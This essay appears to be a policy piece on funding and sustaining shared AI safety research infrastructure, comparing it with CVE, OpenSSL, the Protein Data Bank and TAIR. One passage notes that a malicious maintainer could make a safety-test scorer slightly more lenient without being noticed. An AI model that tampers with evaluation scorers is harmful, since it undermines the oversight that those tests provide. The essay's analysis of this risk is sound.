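The case for public money starts from the gap in computing power between universities and AI companies. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, noted in early 2024 that Stanford had several hundred of Nvidia's best chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. Its writer opposed California's first attempt to regulate advanced models and is generally wary of rules for AI developers. He still wanted the government to build a national research cloud, partly because interpretability and alignment are unsolved scientific problems and the companies publish less and less of what they learn. A federal task force had estimated that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. NDIF's grant is about a third of 1% of that.

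Private money is also available. Goodfire, the interpretability company that now works inside OpenAI, raised $150 million in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). That is almost 17 times NDIF's whole grant. But investors who value a company at $1.25 billion expect it to make money from its products, and graduate students studying why models lie would bring in little revenue.

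The objection is that interpretability changes too quickly for a facility that takes years to plan. Neuronpedia has moved from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and, in May 2026, natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. In July it added another method, the Jacobian lens, and by October it had an improved version. Lin admitted in his funding appeal that nobody knew which shared data would be useful, and he later wrote that his database's structure had been changing significantly from week to week. If a government had spent 2023 designing a national archive of neuron explanations, researchers would have been losing interest in them by the time it finished.

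This is a strong argument against long commitments to particular methods, but a much weaker one against NDIF, which doesn't depend on any of those methods. They all require loading a model and reading its activations, and NDIF lets users write their own operations instead of choosing from a fixed set. Its engineers won't have to rebuild the service when sparse autoencoders go out of fashion. Grants of about a year suit dashboards and trained components, while hosting and the software for reading activations can safely have longer funding.

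Hardware goes out of date, however. Mistral's October model has a trillion parameters. At 16-bit precision it fills two terabytes, so a copy would need at least 25 of the 80-gigabyte processors, compared with 11 for the largest model in NDIF's pilot. A facility funded for engineers but not for new processors would keep running smoothly, but the models it could host would fall further behind the ones people use.

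## What has kept shared resources alive in other fields?

NDIF, Neuronpedia and Inspect Evals all began in 2023 or later, so nobody knows yet whether their arrangements will last. Biologists and programmers have shared databases and software for decades, and researchers have counted how many of these resources closed.

### How long do databases last?

In *Longevity of Biological Databases* (2015), Attwood, Agit and Ellis traced 326 public databases over 18 years. By the end, more than 60% had disappeared and another 14% were archives that nobody updated. About a quarter were still in working order. Most of the working databases were important to their institution's main work and had its core support. But institutions may have given core support to the databases that were already the best, so the count doesn't show how much difference the support made.

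Palaeontologists seem to have lost their databases faster. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology’s digital databases* reports that 118 of them, nearly half of those its researchers found, became inactive within five years, and that fewer than 15% lasted ten. One way to compare the two fields is to suppose that a database has the same chance, d, of closing in every year. The share still running after t years is then

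S(t) = (1 − d)ᵗ

For Attwood and colleagues' databases, d is about 5% a year, or 7% if archives count as closed. For the palaeontology databases, it is about 13% a year over the first five years and at least 21% over the next five. The comparison is rough, because Attwood and colleagues' list may have included databases that had already survived their first few years. The risk in palaeontology rises after the first five years, which the researchers point out is also the usual length of a large research grant.

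A database of marine microfossil records at Berlin's natural history museum had funding in only 16 of the years since 1990 and depended on a single expert. Researchers lost access to it after a cyberattack on the museum.

*Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* found that 26 of 79 databases on how proteins bind to other molecules were completely unavailable. Some were redundant because another database held the same information, but in many cases the information was gone. Losing a grant or a webmaster can be enough to take a database offline. *Save Our Data*, an article in The Scientist by a group of plant scientists, observed that individual researchers had started most such databases, which lasted only as long as their enthusiasm did.

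Other studies look only at databases that survived. *Who Bears the Burden of Long-Lived Molecular Biology Databases?* (Imker) examined those that had stayed available for more than 15 years. Most acknowledged more than one funder, usually including a government, and universities were the most common hosts. These findings describe the survivors, but they can't show that having several funders helps, because the databases that closed may have had several too. The same problem affects Costello's (2014) advice that bigger biodiversity databases do better and that partnerships run most of the successful ones, because a database that lasts has more time to grow and find partners.

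### How often does software outlive its developers?

*Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action* (Schweik and English, 2013) avoided this bias by studying almost everything on SourceForge, then the leading host of open-source software. It counted a project as a success if it had produced three meaningful releases and was useful to at least a few people. Of 174,333 projects in 2009, 39% seemed to have been abandoned before any release and 31% afterwards. Only 14% were successes, and the rest were too young to classify. Among projects with a release and a clear outcome, slightly less than a third succeeded.

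They also surveyed developers. Before the first release, the project leader's hard work and clear goals mattered most for success. Afterwards, successful projects were more likely to have financial backing, small tasks that volunteers could pick up, and many users. A statistical model based mainly on downloads, bug reports, leadership and help from the wider community correctly classified 448 of 500 released projects. Developers' motives didn't distinguish successful projects from failed ones, but people who gave several motives, such as needing the software and being paid to work on it, tended to belong to successful projects.

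Schweik and English conclude that a larger user community causes success, contrary to Olson's expectation that large groups are worse at serving their common interests. Their conclusion is plausible, since users report faults and sometimes become developers. But the download figure was a running total, so projects that kept going would have collected more downloads anyway. The survey also got only 1,403 usable answers from 50,000 invitations, and the people who answered were probably unusual.

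In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a project loses all its main developers. They used file histories to identify the main authors of each file in 1,932 of the most popular projects on GitHub, now the leading host. A project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of people whose departure would put it in serious trouble, measured here as the fewest developers who together were main authors of at least half its files. The truck factor was one in 57% of the projects.

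In 315 of the projects (16%), all the main developers had left. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that somebody else later became a main developer. One new person was enough in 86% of the surviving projects. Nearly two-thirds of the rescues came within a year, and hardly any came after three. Some of the departures may only have been long breaks. Avelino and colleagues counted a year without contributions as leaving, but 18% of the main developers they examined had at some point stopped for longer than that and come back. *Myth* (2024) cites a study of 18 projects in which 45% of the core developers stopped contributing for at least a year.

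Of the 33 rescuers who answered a survey, about half had stepped in because they used the software themselves. The most common obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. Jonah Larson's takeover of TransformerLens fits this pattern, since he already contributed and the previous maintainer could give him access. The survey is less useful for learning how to prevent failure, because it reached only people who succeeded and so missed anyone who gave up after failing to get access.

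These studies found that even among popular software projects, most that lost their main developers had not recovered. The next four cases are all famous partly because they did recover, so they are better evidence of how a rescue can work than of how likely one is.

### CVE: one contract for everybody's list

A CVE number lets a software company, a hospital's technicians and officials issuing a government warning refer to the same flaw without confusion. The programme began in 1999. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs it under a contract with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, with advice from a board of outside experts. Hundreds of authorised organisations, mostly software companies, issue numbers and write records for flaws in their own products, but CISA alone pays for the central system.

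In April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding to run the CVE list would end the next day. The list would stay online, but nobody would add new flaws to it, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Security products and national databases that take their data from CVE would have begun missing new threats. CISA itself was facing deep cuts, and the administration's cost-cutting office had cancelled more than $28 million of MITRE's other contracts.

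CISA extended MITRE's CVE contract hours before it was due to lapse. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the contract's value at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months, to 16 March 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that some board members announced the same day that they were forming a CVE Foundation to remove the programme from a single government's control.

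The programme did not lapse in March 2026 either. In January, officials told the board that there would be "no funding cliff", and CISA later told the trade magazine CSO that the programme was "fully funded". But ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that even the board had not seen the new contract's contents. The board therefore can't tell when the next deadline is. A commentator in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* claims that the foundation had more than enough money to take over and that CISA fought to keep the contract. If this one person's account is right, the programme's problem in 2026 was control of the list more than lack of money.

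One European response to the scare came in January 2026, when a group based in Luxembourg launched a public database for GCVE, a decentralised alternative whose members can number and publish flaws without asking a central body. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Welcome Global Cybersecurity Vulnerability Enumeration Launch* quotes a security researcher who liked having a second system but worried that its records might not match CVE's. The worry is reasonable, because the numbers are useful when everybody uses the same one for each flaw. If half the world's warnings used a different list, somebody would have to match the two.

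The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, instead took over some of the supervision inside CVE. By August 2026 it oversaw 20 of the organisations that issue CVE numbers, including eight that MITRE had previously supervised, according to *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* (Bada, 2026). This keeps a single list and gives a second public body the staff and experience to run part of it, but it doesn't replace American money for the central system.

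Congress has considered making the arrangement more secure. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* on a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt, as DiMolfetta (2026) described in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. This concern is reasonable because AI tools now find flaws so quickly that any procedure set in 2026 might soon be out of date. A law could set the funding and the duty to keep the list, and leave the procedures to the programme.

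Meanwhile, the work has grown. Contributors published more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026, and ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* gives a forecast of 96,000 for the year. CISA responded with a plan to improve the quality of the records. Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) supported the plan's aims but noted that CISA hadn't published figures it already had that would show progress. One complained that a growing share of records lacks a machine-readable name for the affected software. Without this name, a computer can't easily match a flaw to the programs a company has installed. In October, CISA's head of vulnerability response, who helped oversee this work, was preparing to leave after nearly six years (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

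The American agency NIST has kept its National Vulnerability Database open, but the database has fallen behind in adding details such as severity scores to CVE records. ITPro's *The CVE system isn't working* cites research by the security company Sonatype, which found that 64% of 1,552 open-source software flaws disclosed in 2025 had no severity score in the database, and that scores took more than six weeks on average to appear. Sonatype sells security data, so it benefits if people think the free source is inadequate. A count of surviving databases like Attwood's would record NIST's as a success despite the missing and late scores.

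### OpenSSL: the money came after the disaster

OpenSSL is software that encrypts the traffic between websites and their visitors. By 2014 two-thirds of web servers relied on it. Avelino and colleagues write that a single developer maintained it. A few others helped, but only one person worked on it full-time. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Google, Amazon and thousands of other companies used it, and each could leave others to pay for it.

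In April 2014 researchers announced a flaw in OpenSSL called Heartbleed. Someone connected to an affected server could send a short message, ask for it back, and claim that it was up to 64 kilobytes long. OpenSSL didn't check the claimed length, so it returned the message along with whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the secret key that protected the site. A contributor had made the mistake and a core developer had approved the code, which had been in released versions for two years.

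Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation, an industry nonprofit, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, and the money soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. The companies already knew they used OpenSSL, but they learned from Heartbleed how much neglecting it could harm them. The common fund let each company pay a small share, knowing that its competitors were paying too.

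Google and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system preferred to leave, and each made their own version of the software, which the open licence allowed. Separate versions protected them if the original project failed, but also took skilled people away from the version everyone else used.

In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced the Core Infrastructure Initiative with the Open Source Security Foundation, which companies support through membership dues. OpenSSL now also earns money from support contracts, and since 2024 a nonprofit foundation and a company have shared responsibility for it. The project is in far better condition than it was in 2014.

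A fund created after one disaster doesn't necessarily prevent the next, though. In 2021 attackers exploited a severe flaw in Log4j, a small program for recording events, which a handful of volunteers maintained. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool with one overworked maintainer. The culprit had spent more than two years submitting useful changes and had become a co-maintainer. The rescuers in Avelino and colleagues' study usually arrived in much the same way, so a project that badly needs a successor has to risk trusting a stranger. This would be a serious danger for safety tests, because a malicious maintainer could make a scorer slightly more lenient without anyone noticing.

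### The Protein Data Bank: no deposit, no publication

The Protein Data Bank is a free archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It opened in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory with seven structures and now has more than 200,000. Scientists use it to design drugs, and Google DeepMind trained its protein-folding model AlphaFold on it.

For the archive's first two decades, scientists could choose whether to contribute, and many kept their data to themselves. Someone who has spent three years working out a structure has good reason to publish several papers on it before competitors see the details. Around 1990, journals and public funders began to require scientists to deposit their data. A scientist now submits the structure and the measurements behind it, the archive's staff and software check them, and the archive issues an identifier, which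 journals ask for before they publish the paper.

This gets scientists to contribute without the archive having to pay or threaten them, because they already want to publish and the journals control publication. In Olson's terms, publication is the private benefit that gets people to contribute to a public good. The scientists also keep their head start, since the structure stays confidential until the paper appears. GenBank, the archive of genetic sequences, uses the same incentive.

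The Protein Data Bank needs funding for staff as well as rules requiring scientists to deposit their data. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy share the cost of the US centre, while other public bodies and charities pay for partner centres in Europe and Japan. In 2003 the centres formed the Worldwide Protein Data Bank, which sets common rules and keeps one archive with identical copies at each site.

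Its hardest test came in 1998, when the American agencies held a competition to run the archive and Brookhaven, which had run it for 27 years, lost to a group led by Rutgers University. Brookhaven's staff lost their funding, but the archive carried on because the agencies treated paying for it and running it as separate jobs and arranged a handover of several months. CISA could in principle do the same with MITRE's contract.

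An archive with several funders faces cuts more often than an archive with one, but is much less likely to lose all its funding and close. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of pulling out at each renewal. An archive with one funder has a 20% chance of losing everything. If three independent funders each pay a third, the chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, while the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. This calculation assumes that the funders decide separately. Three agencies of one government may all cut their budgets in the same year, so the European and Japanese money is more valuable than money from a fourth American agency would be.

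### TAIR: from a grant to subscriptions

TAIR, The Arabidopsis Information Resource, collects what scientists know about the genes of thale cress, a weed that plant biologists study much as medical researchers study mice. Its curators read new papers and record what each gene does. The National Science Foundation funded TAIR from 1999 to 2013, and by the late 2000s was paying about $1.6 million a year. It phased out the grant because its main job is to fund new research, and TAIR had become a service.

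Oliver, Lock and colleagues warned in *Model organism databases* (2016) that policy changes at major funders were threatening other such databases too.

TAIR's staff founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began charging universities, companies and individual researchers for access. People who don't subscribe can view a limited number of pages a month, and new data becomes free to everyone after a year. In 2016 Reiser and colleagues on the staff reported that TAIR was supporting itself one year after the switch to subscriptions. They had a stake in the result, but TAIR was still operating a decade later.

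The one-year delay gives active researchers a reason to pay, because they want the latest results, while the public eventually gets everything. The AI Incident Database offers its sponsors a head start for the same reason. TAIR could also sell to university libraries, which already had budgets for journals. Researchers at universities that don't subscribe have to wait or ration their visits.

A free alternative did not last as well. In 2013 the foundation started to fund Araport, a new portal for the same plant, but the money ran out after about five years. Because the data was open, a group at the University of Toronto could take over parts of the portal, and TAIR could take over updating the plant's genome annotation.

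### The four cases compared

| | Funders | Is contribution required? | Who governs | What happened when money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | One US agency | Not in general; companies volunteer to number flaws | CISA and MITRE, with an advisory board | A rescue hours before the deadline, then European alternatives |
| OpenSSL | Hardly any before 2014; companies and customers since | No | Its developers, and since 2024 a foundation and a company | It had never had much; after Heartbleed, companies set up a fund |
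| Protein Data Bank | Several public bodies on three continents | Yes, by journals and funders | An international partnership of data centres | The first operator lost its grant, and another took over the archive |
| TAIR | One US agency until 2013, then subscribers | No; curators read published papers | A nonprofit founded by its staff | It charged for access and delayed free release by a year |

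### Do the rules for pastures and fisheries apply?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without either selling them or handing them to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to follow:

- clear boundaries around the resource and the people who may use it
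- rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitoring by people who answer to the users
- penalties that start small and increase for repeated violations
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes
- freedom from outside authorities who would overrule the community
- smaller units organised within larger ones, when the resource is part of a larger system

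Ostrom also studied commons that had failed or were fragile, and found that they followed fewer of the principles. This makes her evidence stronger than a list of practices shared by commons that survived. But she studied common-pool resources such as fish stocks, which can be depleted by use. Reading the Protein Data Bank doesn't deplete it, so limiting the number of readers wouldn't protect it. TAIR does limit access, but only to raise money.

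For shared digital resources, the important limit is on who can change them. Maintainers have little time, and a careless or malicious contribution harms all the users. OpenSSL needed stricter review, and XZ Utils needed a better way to decide whom to admit. But a limit can also shut out the kind of person who rescued projects in Avelino and colleagues' survey. Inspect Evals now accepts code only from approved contributors, so it would benefit from publishing how to become one.

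The principle of monitoring fits the Protein Data Bank well, since the archive checks every structure and publishes a quality report on each one. Its sanctions aren't graduated, because a journal refuses the paper outright, but milder penalties seem unnecessary. The archive is also organised in layers, as a partnership of regional centres, and CVE has moved towards this principle by giving ENISA supervision of part of its network.

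The evidence on whether giving users a say helps keep a shared resource alive is mixed. Schweik and English tested this and found that most SourceForge projects, both successful and abandoned, had a "benevolent dictator", one leader who made the major decisions. They attribute this to the small size of most teams, and found that successful projects adopted more formal rules as they grew. A software library with two maintainers probably doesn't need a council. CVE differs because its board represents people all over the world who depend on the list, yet the board was not shown the contract. The programme also lacks the freedom from outside authority that Ostrom's communities had. When board members tried to organise an independent home for it, the contract stayed with CISA.

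The principle that costs should be proportional to benefits fits least well. OpenSSL's largest users paid almost nothing until 2014, and even the later fund asked companies of very different sizes for similar sums. Ostrom's villagers could see whether a neighbour had helped to clear the canal, but a community can't easily tell who has downloaded free software and ought to be paying for it.

### Which patterns recur?

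In all four cases, somebody was paid to look after the resource, at least after the crisis. This agrees with what Attwood and colleagues found about core support and what Schweik and English found about financial backing. It's close to common sense, but many of the arrangements behind AI safety tools still have nobody paid to do this work.

In several cases, someone else could also take over the resource. Rutgers received a complete archive from Brookhaven, Google could copy OpenSSL, and others could build on Araport's data. In the projects Avelino and colleagues studied, one willing person was usually enough. An open licence allows a takeover but doesn't guarantee one, since all 187 projects that did not recover were also open.

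Most people who depended on CVE or OpenSSL learned how fragile the funding was only when it had almost failed or had already led to damage. TAIR had several years' notice and used that time to find another source of income, and the handover of the Protein Data Bank also followed a timetable. Four cases are too few to prove that early notice helps, but giving it costs a funder almost nothing.

Other lessons have much less evidence behind them. Subscriptions rescued one plant database with many institutional customers. Compulsory deposit worked in fields where scientists need to publish in journals. OpenSSL shows that competitors will share costs after a disaster, but not how to get them to do so beforehand. For each of these successes, several databases may have tried the same thing and closed without anyone writing about them. A proper test would start with a list of resources that lost their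 main grant in the same year, record what each did next, and check all of them ten years later. No published study seems to have done this.

### What is different about AI safety?

A protein structure from 1980 is still useful, and a CVE number from 1999 still identifies the same flaw. A safety test stops being useful even if somebody maintains it perfectly, because models learn its answers or become able to solve all of it. If a library loses a fifth of its useful tests each year and nobody replaces them, 0.8⁵, or about a third, will still be useful at the end of a five-year grant. The survival studies would still count the library as alive, because its website would work and its code would run. A funder of evaluations therefore has to pay for new tests as well as repairs, while a funder of an archive can concentrate on keeping what it has. Incident records are more like an archive, since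 people can still learn from old failures.

The users of evaluations are often the ones being tested. OpenSSL's users all wanted it to be secure, so their money came with no obvious conflict of interest, unlike an AI developer's payment for a test of its own model. CVE is a closer comparison, because software companies assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products and sometimes don't want to. A researcher can then appeal to a higher body in the programme, which can issue the number itself, so a company can delay the record of a flaw but can't easily prevent it. An incident database that accepted reports from developers would need a similar rule.

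AI developers don't depend on journals as biologists do, because they can announce a model on their own websites with whatever test results they choose. The closest equivalent to a journal's rule that researchers deposit their data would have to come from someone whose approval developers need, such as a government buyer, an insurer or a large business customer.

These cases are less useful as models for tests that must stay secret. The Protein Data Bank and CVE both keep some information confidential, but only until a specific event. A structure becomes public when the paper is published, and researchers usually hold back the details of a flaw until the company has fixed it. A test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon may remain dangerous for decades, so it has no such release date. Nobody outside can copy it in advance or continue it if its owner closes. If the American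 institute lost its budget, a classified test could disappear even though many people would have paid to keep it. The institute could reduce that risk by giving a working copy and its documentation to a second cleared body, such as a national laboratory or an allied government's institute, which would run the test once a year to check that it still can.
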